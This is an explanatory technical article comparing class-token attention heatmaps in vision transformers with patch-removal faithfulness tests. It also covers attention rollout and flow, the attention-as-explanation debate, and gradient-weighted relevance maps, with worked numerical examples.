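# Class-token attention maps and patch-removal tests in vision transformers: when they disagree and why

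## How class-token attention and patch-removal tests each rank an image's patches

A vision transformer is a neural network that splits an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Many of these networks add an extra vector, called the class token, that gathers information from the patches and passes it to the classifier. In each layer, the class token gives every patch an attention weight, and plotting these weights at the patches' positions in the image produces a heatmap. People often read the heatmap as an explanation of the label, assuming that only the bright patches mattered.

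Patch-removal tests rank the same patches without using the network's internal values. The experimenter removes patches, or puts them back, and records how the output changes. This ranking often disagrees with the attention heatmap, sometimes because the heatmap is misleading, since attention is only one part of the computation, and sometimes because the test is unreliable, since an image with missing patches is unlike the network's training images.

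### From pixels to a class score

The standard vision transformer design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). The network cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of P × P pixels, so a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches becomes a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. It turns each patch into a patch token by flattening the pixel values into a list, multiplying the list by a learned matrix to get a vector of D numbers, and adding a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The network then places the class token, usually written [CLS], at the front of the sequence. Its starting value is learned during training and is the same for every image.

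These 197 vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The Base model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe has 12 layers, vectors of length 768 and 86 million parameters. Each layer contains two blocks. Self-attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (a small two-layer network) then transforms each token separately. A residual connection runs around each block, which means that the network adds the block's output to the block's input and does not overwrite it. Leaving aside a normalisation step before each block, one layer computes

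z′ = attention(z) + z
z_next = feed-forward(z′) + z′

After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token to compute a score for each class. In fine-tuned models, the classifier is a single linear layer, and each class's score is the dot product of its weight vector w with the final class token. Anything a patch contributes to the label must therefore reach the class token through attention at some layer, which makes it tempting to use attention weights to explain the label.

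To compute attention, each token produces three vectors through learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. Write q for the class token's query, K for the matrix whose rows are all the tokens' keys, d for the length of a key and vᵢ for the value of token i. Then

a = softmax(qKᵀ/√d)
o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

The product qKᵀ gives one number per token, which is large where the key points the same way as the query. Dividing by √d keeps these numbers from growing with the number of entries in the vectors. Softmax exponentiates each number and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to one. For example, scaled products of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 become weights of about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The output o is the weighted average of the values using these weights.

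A layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own smaller matrices. The Base model has 12 heads per layer, with keys of length 64. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix.

### The class-token row as a heatmap

For a 196-patch image, the vector a has 197 entries, one for each patch and one for the class token itself. The raw attention map leaves out the class token's entry and arranges the other 196 in a 14 × 14 grid, enlarged to the size of the image.

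By convention the map comes from the last layer. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) popularized these maps in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* with DINO, a method that trains a vision transformer without labels. They showed a separate map for each head, and different heads highlighted different objects or parts, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes. A survey, *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024), describes averaging the last layer's heads into one map. Either way, the map shows only a small part of what the network computes. A 12-layer model with 12 heads per layer produces 144 class-token rows for each image, and an averaged last-layer map uses 12 of them.

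Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, call the belief behind these maps the patch integration assumption. On this view, the class token is in effect a weighted average of local patch features, so the weights show where the information came from. The formula for o partly supports that reading, but it also shows three ways the reading can be wrong.

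The map shows only a, but the output depends on both a and v. A patch with a large weight and a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the output, a possibility that Lappe and Giese also raise. Because the weights are never negative, the map also cannot mark a patch whose content counts against the class. The formula doesn't include the class, so an image has the same last-layer attention map whether it is used to explain a high score for "dog" or a low score for "ball". For this reason, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) left the attention rows blank in the table that compares explanation methods on classes other than the correct one in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*.

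### Removing and restoring patches

Occlusion is the oldest removal test. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, a 2013 paper on an earlier kind of image classifier, describes sliding a grey square across an image and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply. When it covered the face but left a nearby ball in view, the top label became "tennis ball". The same experiment also produced an early example of the disagreement discussed here. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the class probability depended most on the wheel.

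For a vision transformer the natural unit is one patch. Writing f(x) for the class score of image x, the single-patch score is

dropᵢ = f(x) − f(x without patch i)

A large positive drop means the patch supported the class, while a negative drop means the score rose when the patch was removed. A 196-patch image needs 197 runs of the network, one for the intact image and one with each patch removed.

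The experimenter must choose how to remove patch i. One option is to paint over its pixels with zeros, a mean colour or a blur, but the choice of fill can change the result. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) found that a blur reversed their ordering of model families. In a transformer, the experimenter can also remove a patch without filling it in. Covert and colleagues set the scaled products for the missing patch to a large negative number before the softmax in every layer. The exponential of that number is practically zero, so the patch's weight is too, and the other weights grow until they again add up to one.

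Spearman's rank correlation then compares the order of the patches under attention with their order under the drop. For n patches without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between patch i's two ranks. Identical orders give +1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around zero, so a high ρ speaks for the map. It counts every rank alike. In a photograph with a small object, most of the 196 patches are background, and shuffling them can move ρ a good deal even if both rankings agree on the few patches that matter.

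Cumulative tests put more weight on the top or the bottom of the ranking. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, used a heatmap to rank locations in an image, then destroyed them one after another, starting with the most relevant. They overwrote regions of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, stopped after 100 regions (15.7% of the image), and repeated the process ten times to average out the randomness. In this most-important-first removal, the score falls fast if the regions ranked highest are the ones the classifier depends on.

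Samek and colleagues measured the area over the curve, which is the starting score minus the score after each step, averaged over the steps, so larger values are better. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gave the test its other common name, deletion, and reported the area under the curve (AUC) of class probability against the share of the image removed, where smaller values are better. The two measures give the same information when they cover the same steps, but a reader who confuses them will draw the opposite conclusion from a table.

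In least-important-first removal, a good map makes the score fall slowly, because the low-ranked patches removed early are unnecessary for the classification. A high AUC is therefore better. Insertion, the companion test in the RISE paper, starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the top-ranked parts first. A good map makes the score rise quickly, so a high AUC is again better.

| Test | What the experimenter does | Result that favours the map |
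|---|---|---|
| Single-patch occlusion | Removes each patch alone, then compares the drops with the map's scores | Spearman correlation near +1 |
| Most-important-first removal (deletion) | Removes patches from the top of the ranking | Fast fall, low AUC |
| Least-important-first removal | Removes patches from the bottom of the ranking | Slow fall, high AUC |
| Insertion | Restores patches from the top of the ranking | Fast rise, high AUC |

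Restoring patches from the top of a ranking produces the same partial images as removing them from the bottom, in reverse order, if both tests use the same fill. The two tests then have the same AUC. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) relies on this kind of conversion between restoration and removal, and reports only the two removal scores. Petsiuk and colleagues delete to a constant value but restore onto a blurred copy, so their two curves are not mirror images.

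An AUC reduces a whole curve to one number, which is easy to overinterpret. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a deletion AUC of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier completely stops recognizing the bird. That is right if the probability stays near one and then collapses, but a probability that fell to 0.27 at the first step and stayed there would give the same AUC.

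Insertion and deletion scores should be compared with those of a random order, which vary a lot between data sets. Covert and colleagues averaged insertion and deletion AUC over 1,000 images for a Base-size vision transformer, after fine-tuning the classifier to handle masked patches. On ImageNette, a ten-class set of everyday photographs, a random order scored 0.951 in both tests. Last-layer attention clearly improved the deletion score, to 0.793, but scored 0.962 on insertion, where the random score left little room for improvement. On MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays, the deletion AUC was 0.847 for a random order and 0.592 for attention. The raw attention map therefore carries information about what the classifier uses, at least in these models and with this way of removing patches.

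The same experiment gives a reason not to use single-patch occlusion as the standard for judging other rankings. On ImageNette, ranking patches by their individual drops gave a deletion AUC of 0.917, much worse than attention, even though the ranking itself came from removals. On insertion, the individual drops did better than attention, with an AUC of 0.969. The effect of removing a patch can depend on which others have already been removed.

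### Faithfulness and localisation

All of these tests measure faithfulness, meaning how well a map's scores match the effect of a stated intervention on the output. Jia and colleagues apply the term to the combination of model, explanation method and form of removal. This seems right, because a heatmap's faithfulness can only be defined relative to a particular intervention on a particular model.

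Localisation is a different property: how well the map overlaps the object that a human annotator has outlined. Caron and colleagues made a mask from the patches that hold 60% of a head's attention and compared it with the outlined objects in the PASCAL VOC 2012 images. They scored the match by Jaccard similarity, the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. For the best head, their small model with 16-pixel patches scored 45.9 after DINO training and 27.3 after ordinary training with labels, while a random baseline scored 22.0.

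The overlap scores do not show that the DINO map is the better explanation. DINO trains the class token without labels, so the network makes no class decision for the map to explain. The model trained with labels classifies ImageNet photographs with about 80% accuracy. Its best map overlaps objects only slightly better than the baseline, but the overlap score does not show whether that map is faithful.

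The overlap also depends on the layer. *Teaching Matters* (2022) repeated the overlap measurement at every layer and found that the late-layer maps of label-trained models and of CLIP (a model trained on images paired with captions) were much worse than those of self-supervised models, but the gap was smaller in the early and middle layers. A poor last-layer mask may therefore reflect the choice of layer more than the information the model has extracted about the scene.

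Petsiuk and colleagues explain the distinction with a photograph of a car on a road. If a classifier relied on the road, a faithful map would highlight the road and get a low overlap score for missing the car. Samek and colleagues similarly write that "a heatmap is not a segmentation mask", using a handwritten 3 as their example. Colouring in the whole digit gives a perfect segmentation, but it does not show why the image is a 3 and not an 8, since part of the evidence is the absence of strokes on the left.

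A model's prediction often does depend on the object itself, as it did on the dog's face in the occlusion experiment, but the experimenters had to cover the face to find that out. A map that traces the object neatly shows good localisation, but its faithfulness still has to be tested.

### A three-patch example

A toy network is enough to make attention and removal disagree. Suppose the image has three patches, A, B and C, and the network consists of one attention head followed by a linear classifier. Because the classifier is linear, it can act on each value vector separately: the class score is Σᵢ aᵢ(w·vᵢ), and each patch's value reduces to one number, the amount it would add to the score at full weight. Let the attention weights be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let these numbers be 0.1, 2.0 and −1.0. Then

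score = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.1 × (−1.0) = 0.06 + 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.56

Masking one patch at a time before the softmax rescales the other two weights to sum to 1. Without A, the weights on B and C become 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the score is 0.75 × 2.0 − 0.25 × 1.0 = 1.25. Without B, the weights on A and C are 6/7 and 1/7, and the score is about −0.06. Without C, the weights on A and B are 2/3 and 1/3, and the score is about 0.73.

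| Patch | Attention | Value | Score without it | Drop | Rank by attention | Rank by drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.25 | −0.69 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.0 | −0.06 | 0.62 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | −1.0 | 0.73 | −0.17 | 3 | 2 |

Patch A is the brightest in the heatmap, and removing it more than doubles the score. The rank differences are 2, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 6, so the Spearman correlation ρ is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. With only three patches, ρ can take four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), so this example illustrates the arithmetic and is not evidence about real networks.

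A little algebra shows where the reversal comes from. Under this kind of removal,

dropᵢ = aᵢ/(1 − aᵢ) × (valueᵢ − score)

Attention determines the size of the multiplier. The sign of the change depends on whether the patch's value is above or below the current score, which is the weighted average of all the values. A has 60% of the weight and a value of 0.1, below the score of 0.56, so it pulls the average down. When A is removed, B receives three quarters of the attention.

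The result also depends on how the experimenter removes the patch. Suppose they set its weight to zero after the softmax and leave the other weights alone, a variant that Covert and colleagues also tried. The drop then equals attention times value, which is 0.06 for A, 0.60 for B and −0.10 for C. With the same image, weights and heatmap, B still comes first, but A is now second and C last, and the correlation with attention becomes +0.5.

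Cumulative removal gives another comparison of the two rankings. With masking before the softmax again, removing patches in attention order (A, B, C) takes the score from 0.56 to 1.25 and then to −1.0, when only C is left. The average of these three scores, a rough AUC that leaves out the empty image, is 0.27. Removing patches in order of their individual drops (B, C, A) gives 0.56, −0.06 and 0.10, an average of 0.20. Lower is better for deletion, so the drop order does slightly better. Removing B and then A does better than either, averaging −0.17, because once B is gone, removing A lowers the score to −1.0. The difference between the two rankings is much larger for insertion. Restoring patches in attention order gives 0.10, 0.73 and 0.56, an average of 0.46, while restoring B, then C, then A gives 2.0, 1.25 and 0.56, an average of 1.27.

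The example leaves out most of a real network, including the earlier layers. In a 12-layer model, the patch tokens have exchanged information eleven times before the last attention step, so the token at A's position may carry content from B, and removing A's pixels changes the other tokens' keys and values as well as the class token's query. Attention rollout and attention flow are attempts to account for this mixing by combining the attention weights of all the layers. The example also has no residual path, which lets information the class token gathered in earlier layers reach the classifier without passing through the last layer's attention weights. It also lacks a feed-forward block, which is non-linear, so the class score in a real network is not a simple sum with one term per patch.

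## Attention rollout and attention flow: the original word-removal experiment

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout and attention flow for language models and tested them only on text. Abnar and Zuidema designed both methods to correct for the mixing of tokens in earlier layers, which the three-patch example left out.

### Why last-layer weights can mislead

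Because of this mixing, the vector at a given position may carry mostly information from other positions by the last layer. The class token's weight on that position applies to the whole mixture, but the heatmap shows it at the location of the original patch.

Abnar and Zuidema saw signs of this in their own model. Above the third layer, the class token's attention weights were almost uniform over the words and showed no interpretable pattern. They took this to mean that the vectors had come to carry similar information. If so, it matters little which ones the class token attends to.

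Attention rollout and attention flow both trace attention weights back to the input. They treat the network as a graph with one node for each token at each layer, and connect every node to all the nodes in the layer below. The attention weights, normally averaged over heads, are the weights of these connections.

### The two algorithms

Attention rollout reads each weight as a proportion. It starts from the head-averaged attention matrix A of each layer, where row i holds the weights that token i gives to every token. To account for the residual connection, Abnar and Zuidema add the identity matrix I, which passes each token on unchanged. They then halve the sum so that every row still adds up to one:

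Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

For a network with L layers, rollout multiplies these matrices from the top layer down to the first:

R = Â_L · Â_(L−1) · … · Â₁

The map is the class token's row of R, without the token's entry for itself. The entry of Â₂Â₁ for tokens i and j is the sum of Â₂(i,k) × Â₁(k,j) over every intermediate token k. Each product corresponds to one path through the graph, so multiplying the matrices sums over all paths between i and j.

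*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) writes the formula with I + A and no halving, which doubles every entry once per layer but leaves the ranking unchanged. Rollout assumes an equal split between A and I, and this does affect the ranking. The actual share of a token's new vector that comes from attention depends on the lengths and directions of the vectors, which differ between layers and images. Rollout also leaves out the values and the feed-forward blocks.

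Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A patch's score is the largest amount that can flow between the class token's node at the top and that patch's node at the input without exceeding any pipe's capacity. At every node in between, inflow must equal outflow. A typical algorithm finds a route with spare capacity, sends as much along it as its narrowest pipe allows, and repeats, rerouting earlier flow where that helps, until no route has room left. It runs separately for each patch, starting with empty pipes.

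Attention flow scores a single path by its smallest weight, while rollout uses the product of its weights. In networks of more than two layers, different paths can share a connection, so the total flow cannot be found by adding up the smallest weight of every path.

Attention flow requires much more computation than attention rollout. Abnar and Zuidema give bounds of O(d·n²) for rollout and O(d²·n⁴) for flow, where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens, so the bound for flow is the square of the bound for rollout. For a 20-token sentence in a six-layer model, d·n² is 2,400 and its square is 5.76 million. For a 12-layer vision transformer with 197 tokens, the figures are about 466,000 and 217 billion. These bounds ignore constant factors, so they show how computation grows but do not predict running times.

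### A two-layer example

Suppose a two-layer example has a class token and two patches, a and b. In layer 1, the class token's attention row is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), in the order class token, a, b. Patch a's row is (0, 0.2, 0.8), so most of its attention output comes from b. Patch b's row is (0, 0, 1). In layer 2, the class token's row is (0, 0.9, 0.1), so the raw attention map gives 0.9 to a and 0.1 to b.

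Adding the identity matrix and halving turns the layer 1 rows into (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0, 0.6, 0.4) and (0, 0, 1). The class token's layer 2 row becomes (0.5, 0.45, 0.05). Each patch then has three paths to the class token, one through each token's position after layer 1:

rollout(a) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.37
rollout(b) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.33

With only two layers, the paths to any one patch share no pipes, so the flow is the sum of the smallest weights:

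flow(a) = min(0.5, 0.2) + min(0.45, 0.6) + min(0.05, 0) = 0.65
flow(b) = min(0.5, 0.2) + min(0.45, 0.4) + min(0.05, 1) = 0.65

| Map | Class token's own entry | Patch a | Patch b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, layer 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Product of the layers without the identity matrix | 0 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Attention rollout | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Attention flow | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

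Raw attention scores *a* nine times as high as *b*. Rollout gives them almost equal scores, because much of the information the class token receives from *a*'s position came from *b*. Flow scores them equally. Abnar and Zuidema likewise found that flow spread its scores over a set of important words without sharp distinctions, while rollout was more focused.

Which patch ranks higher depends on the residual assumption. Without the identity matrix (second row of the table), b leads by 0.82 to 0.18. If the residual connection gets a share r of each layer and attention gets 1 − r, the two patches tie at r = 4/9, or about 0.44. Rollout uses r = 0.5, which puts a just ahead, but r = 0.4 would put b ahead.

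The theoretical standing of flow scores has been disputed. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) argues that flow scores, unlike raw attention and rollout, are guaranteed to be Shapley values. A Shapley value is a player's average contribution to a team's payoff over all the orders in which the players could join. The paper computes one maximum flow through the whole graph and treats the flow through each token in a layer as that token's Shapley value, with the total flow as the payoff.

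Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, objected that a maximum flow need not be unique. In the two-patch example, a single flow to all three inputs always totals 1, but patch a's share can be anything from 0.05 to 0.65, depending on the routes the algorithm chooses. Computing a separate maximum flow for each patch, as in the table, avoids the ambiguity. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) bases its Shapley argument on such separate flows and describes the resulting correspondence as trivial. In both constructions, the payoff is an amount of flow through the attention graph, so dividing it fairly does not show how the class score would change if a patch were missing.

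### The word-removal experiment

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, given the words before it. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should be singular because it must agree with "key", not the nearer noun "cabinets". The task suits the experiment well because grammar determines which word should matter. The model had six layers, eight heads per layer and vectors of length 128. It classified from a class token, as many vision transformers do, and its accuracy was 96%.

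"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" computed removal scores by replacing one word at a time with an unknown-word token and measuring the effect on the probability of the correct answer. It then computed the Spearman correlation between these scores and each attention-based map, at every layer, for each of 2,000 test sentences. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of these correlations over sentences.

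| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 ± 0.27 | 0.32 ± 0.26 | 0.32 ± 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.10 ± 0.43 | 0.38 ± 0.27 | 0.44 ± 0.29 |
| 3 | −0.11 ± 0.49 | 0.51 ± 0.26 | 0.70 ± 0.25 |
| 4 | −0.09 ± 0.52 | 0.62 ± 0.26 | 0.70 ± 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.20 ± 0.45 | 0.70 ± 0.25 | 0.71 ± 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.29 ± 0.39 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 0.70 ± 0.22 |

At the last layer, attention rollout and attention flow both agree with word removal far better than raw attention does. The gap is about 0.4, which is too large to be due to chance, since with 2,000 sentences the standard error of each mean is below 0.01. The difference between rollout and flow at that layer is too small to rank them.

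The standard deviation matters more than the average to someone reading a single heatmap. A sentence one standard deviation below the mean has a correlation of −0.10 for raw attention and 0.48 for flow. Some of the spread comes from short inputs. For five words, correlations between unrelated rankings have a standard deviation of 0.5, so a method with a good average can still produce individual maps that are badly wrong.

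Raw attention at layer 1 scored 0.69, almost as high as the best results for rollout and flow. This fits the mixing explanation, because at layer 1 the class token still attends to vectors that each describe a single word. The score also narrows the claim for rollout and flow, which greatly improve on this model's last-layer map but barely improve on its best raw map.

The layer 1 scores for rollout and flow are harder to explain. In that layer, both differ from raw attention only by the added identity matrix, which raises the class token's weight on itself and halves its weights on the words. The order of the words stays the same, yet the correlation falls from 0.69 to 0.32. Abnar and Zuidema do not comment on the drop. One possible reason is that they kept the class token's own entry in the ranking, where the added 0.5 would put it first. The effect would fade in higher layers, since each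 layer halves the weight of the purely residual path. Part of rollout's rise from 0.32 to 0.71 may therefore reflect how they computed the correlation.

The results were similar when the comparison used input gradients, which measure how quickly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's vector, while removal replaces the whole word. At layer 6, the correlations with gradients were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. Flow has a clearer lead over rollout than in the removal test, but raw attention is much closer to both, so how far it falls behind depends on the measure of importance. At layer 1, raw attention's correlation with gradients was 0.53.

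The averages don't show that rollout and flow can give high scores to misleading words. In one correctly classified sentence, both methods gave high scores to the subject, "article", and to "systems", a plural noun that points to the wrong answer. Chefer and colleagues point out that rollout, like raw attention, cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it and gives every class the same map. The same is true of flow.

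### Results on other language models

Abnar and Zuidema also tried DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, on movie-review sentiment. They used 100 sentences and compared the maps only with gradients. At layer 6, the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with standard deviations of about 0.2. None of the maps agreed much with the gradients, and the differences between the maps are small for a sample of this size. The strong results on verb number may be largely due to the small model and the simple task.

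Azarkhalili and Libbrecht ran a broader test on five data sets. They masked from 10% to 90% of the words, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked words in each map, and averaged the fall in the predicted class's probability. As with patches, a good map gives a large fall when the highest-ranked words are masked first and a small fall when the lowest-ranked words are.

| Data set | Top first: raw / rollout / flow | Bottom first: raw / rollout / flow |
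|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 0.348 / 0.322 / 0.371 | 0.184 / 0.221 / 0.199 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.329 / 0.354 / 0.313 | 0.151 / 0.123 / 0.061 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.383 / 0.260 / 0.398 | 0.157 / 0.169 / 0.153 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.353 / 0.304 / 0.388 | 0.129 / 0.171 / 0.388 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.301 / 0.249 / 0.352 | 0.101 / 0.117 / 0.106 |

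Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five data sets, whether the top-ranked or bottom-ranked words were removed first. Flow had the best top-first score on four, but its bottom-first results are mixed. Its bottom-first score for Amazon matches its top-first score to three decimals, which looks like a copying error. The large advantage over raw attention in the verb experiment does not generalize to these models, at least for rollout.

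### The dispute over attention as explanation

A year before rollout and flow appeared, language-model researchers were arguing about whether attention explains anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word in both directions and then apply a single attention layer. They compared the attention weights with the effect of leaving out each word, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

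The agreement was weak, with a mean τ of about 0.3 on IMDB film reviews and between 0.05 and 0.14 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately, the correlation with word removal rose by about 0.375 on average. This is good evidence that mixing information between words causes much of the disagreement, because both kinds of network used attention but only the simple one kept the words separate before applying it.

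Jain and Wallace acknowledged that word removal is not a ground truth and that many irrelevant words can add noise to τ. But noise alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement between attention and removal, since removal and gradient scores generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

Their other experiment left the words in place and changed the attention weights. For one negative film review, they moved the attention from "waste" to unrelated words such as "was", and the prediction stayed the same. They concluded that a heatmap highlighting "waste" could not explain the prediction, since very different attention weights produced the same result.

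In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that a trained network computes its attention weights from the input, so weights chosen by hand for one sentence do not belong to any trained model. They also argued that attention can offer one explanation among several. They then trained new models to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. This produced such models, but their attention differed less from the original than the hand-chosen weights did.

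They then passed the attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. On IMDB, its F1 score (an accuracy measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to produce different attention. The original weights therefore contained useful information about the words.

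Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some tasks hardly need attention. On the hockey and baseball posts, making all the attention weights equal lowered F1 only from 0.942 to 0.934. This may partly explain why Jain and Wallace found such low correlations there.

Both sides accept the part of the exchange that matters for heatmaps and removal tests. Wiegreffe and Pinter called the correlation experiments convincing and disputed only the experiments with altered weights. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) also describes their reply as partly agreeing with the correlation finding. Attention weights can reflect something the network has learned and still rank the words differently from removal.

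*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes another experiment from the same period, in which Serrano and Smith removed words until the model's decision flipped. Rankings that combined attention with its gradient predicted the important words better than attention alone.

### What does not carry over to images

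Vision transformers also have attention matrices, a class token and the mixing problem, but the removal method is harder to transfer to them. A language model's vocabulary usually includes a token for unknown words, while images have no standard "unknown patch". *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested nine fill values on a vision transformer and found that deletion scores depended too heavily on the fill to be reliable.

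Words and image patches also differ in how much they reveal on their own. The word "key" is recognizably singular without context, while a 16 × 16 patch of fur or sky rarely identifies an object. The good result for raw attention at layer 1 may therefore be specific to text. Many patches in a photograph also look alike, so removing one may have little effect even if the group is essential. And photographs have no rule like subject-verb agreement that the experimenter could use to determine in advance which patch should decide the answer.

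Using the same map for every class also matters more with images, because an image classifier may choose among a thousand classes. The verb task had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other.

Rollout has had mixed results in removal tests on images. It did better than last-layer attention in Jia and colleagues' test on images of defective silicon wafers, but worse in Covert and colleagues' deletion test on everyday photographs.

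### Has anyone tested attention flow on vision transformers?

There is hardly any evidence on how attention flow performs on images. Chefer and colleagues included rollout in their image experiments but left out flow because it was too slow. *AtMan* (2023) rules out flow for large language models because it requires too much computation. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) compares ways of choosing important patches, including last-layer attention, rollout and gradient-weighted attention, but not flow. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested flow, but only on text.

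Some descriptions make the evidence for attention flow on images look stronger than it is. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a survey, mentions that researchers extended both rollout and flow to vision models, but its discussion of them gives no removal results for flow on images. Other papers use the name "attention flow" for different methods. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) shows "attention flows" for nine vision transformers, but these maps accumulate from one block to the next. In *A comparative study of explainability methods for whole slide classification*, a figure labelled "Attention Flow" shows weights multiplied along paths, which is rollout.

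None of these works reports a removal test of maximum-flow attention on a vision transformer, so the method's faithfulness on images is essentially unknown. Such a test may be computationally feasible. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found that their own flow-based method took about as long in practice as other explanation methods on text, although its running time grows with the number of tokens. A small vision transformer and a few hundred images might be enough for a first comparison with rollout.

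## Gradient-weighted relevance maps: removal tests on image classifiers

Gradient-weighted relevance maps measure how the score of one chosen class depends on each attention weight, so the map for "dog" can differ from the map for "ball" in the same photograph. They use both the value vectors and the class score, while attention rollout and attention flow follow attention through all the layers of a network without using either. In most removal tests on image classifiers, gradient-weighted maps rank patches better than attention alone.

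### Transformer Attribution

Chefer and colleagues proposed a gradient-weighted relevance method in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, and later papers call it Transformer Attribution. It computes a relevance and a gradient for every attention weight and multiplies them.

The relevance comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older technique that divides up a class score by working backwards from the output. The chosen class starts with a relevance of 1 and every other class with 0. Each layer then passes the relevance of its outputs back to its inputs, in proportion to what each input contributed. For inputs xⱼ, weights wⱼᵢ and an output i with relevance Rᵢ, the rule is

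Rⱼ = Σᵢ (xⱼwⱼᵢ / Σₖ xₖwₖᵢ) × Rᵢ

where both sums include only products that are zero or positive. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to an output with relevance 1, they receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The total stays at 1, a property known as conservation.

Residual connections and attention both cause problems for this scheme. If a residual connection adds 1,000 and −999 to get 1, a proportional split gives the two branches relevances of 1,000 and −999, which add up to the right total but are useless. Attention multiplies two computed quantities, the weights and the values, and a proportional rule gives the full relevance to each, which doubles the total. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the two shares after every such step so that neither is negative and they add up to the original total. In the residual example, each branch ends up with about half.

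The gradient ∇A is the derivative of the class score with respect to each attention weight. It measures how fast the score would rise if that weight alone grew slightly. With R now standing for the matrix of relevances at the attention weights, each layer's matrix is

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and ⁺ means replacing negative results with zero. This happens before the averaging, so a head that counts against the class cannot cancel one that supports it. The identity matrix I stands for the residual connection, as in rollout. The layers are then combined in the same way as in rollout:

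C = Ā_L · Ā_(L−1) · … · Ā₁

The class token's row of C, without its entry for itself, is the heatmap.

### GAE, a version without relevance propagation

Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replaced the relevance with the attention weight itself. Their method, GAE for short, computes

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺
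C ← C + Ā · C

The second line starts with C equal to the identity matrix and runs once per layer, from the bottom up, which gives (I + Ā_L) · … · (I + Ā₁). On an ordinary vision transformer, the methods therefore differ only in whether they use A or R. They differ more in practice, because LRP requires special code for every type of layer, while GAE needs only the attention weights and their gradients.

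In the three-patch network from the first section, the score is the sum of each patch's attention times its value, so the gradient for each attention weight is the patch's value. Multiplying gradient by attention gives 0.06 for A, 0.60 for B and −0.10 for C, and the map sets the negative result to 0. Weighting by the gradient therefore puts B first, although A has twice as much attention.

The gradient also makes the map depend on the class. Suppose the classifier has a second class, for which the patches have values of 0.1, −1.0 and 2.0. The attention weights are still 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the products are now 0.06, −0.30 and 0.20, so C ranks first. Both of Chefer's methods discard negative products, so B drops out and neither method shows evidence against a class.

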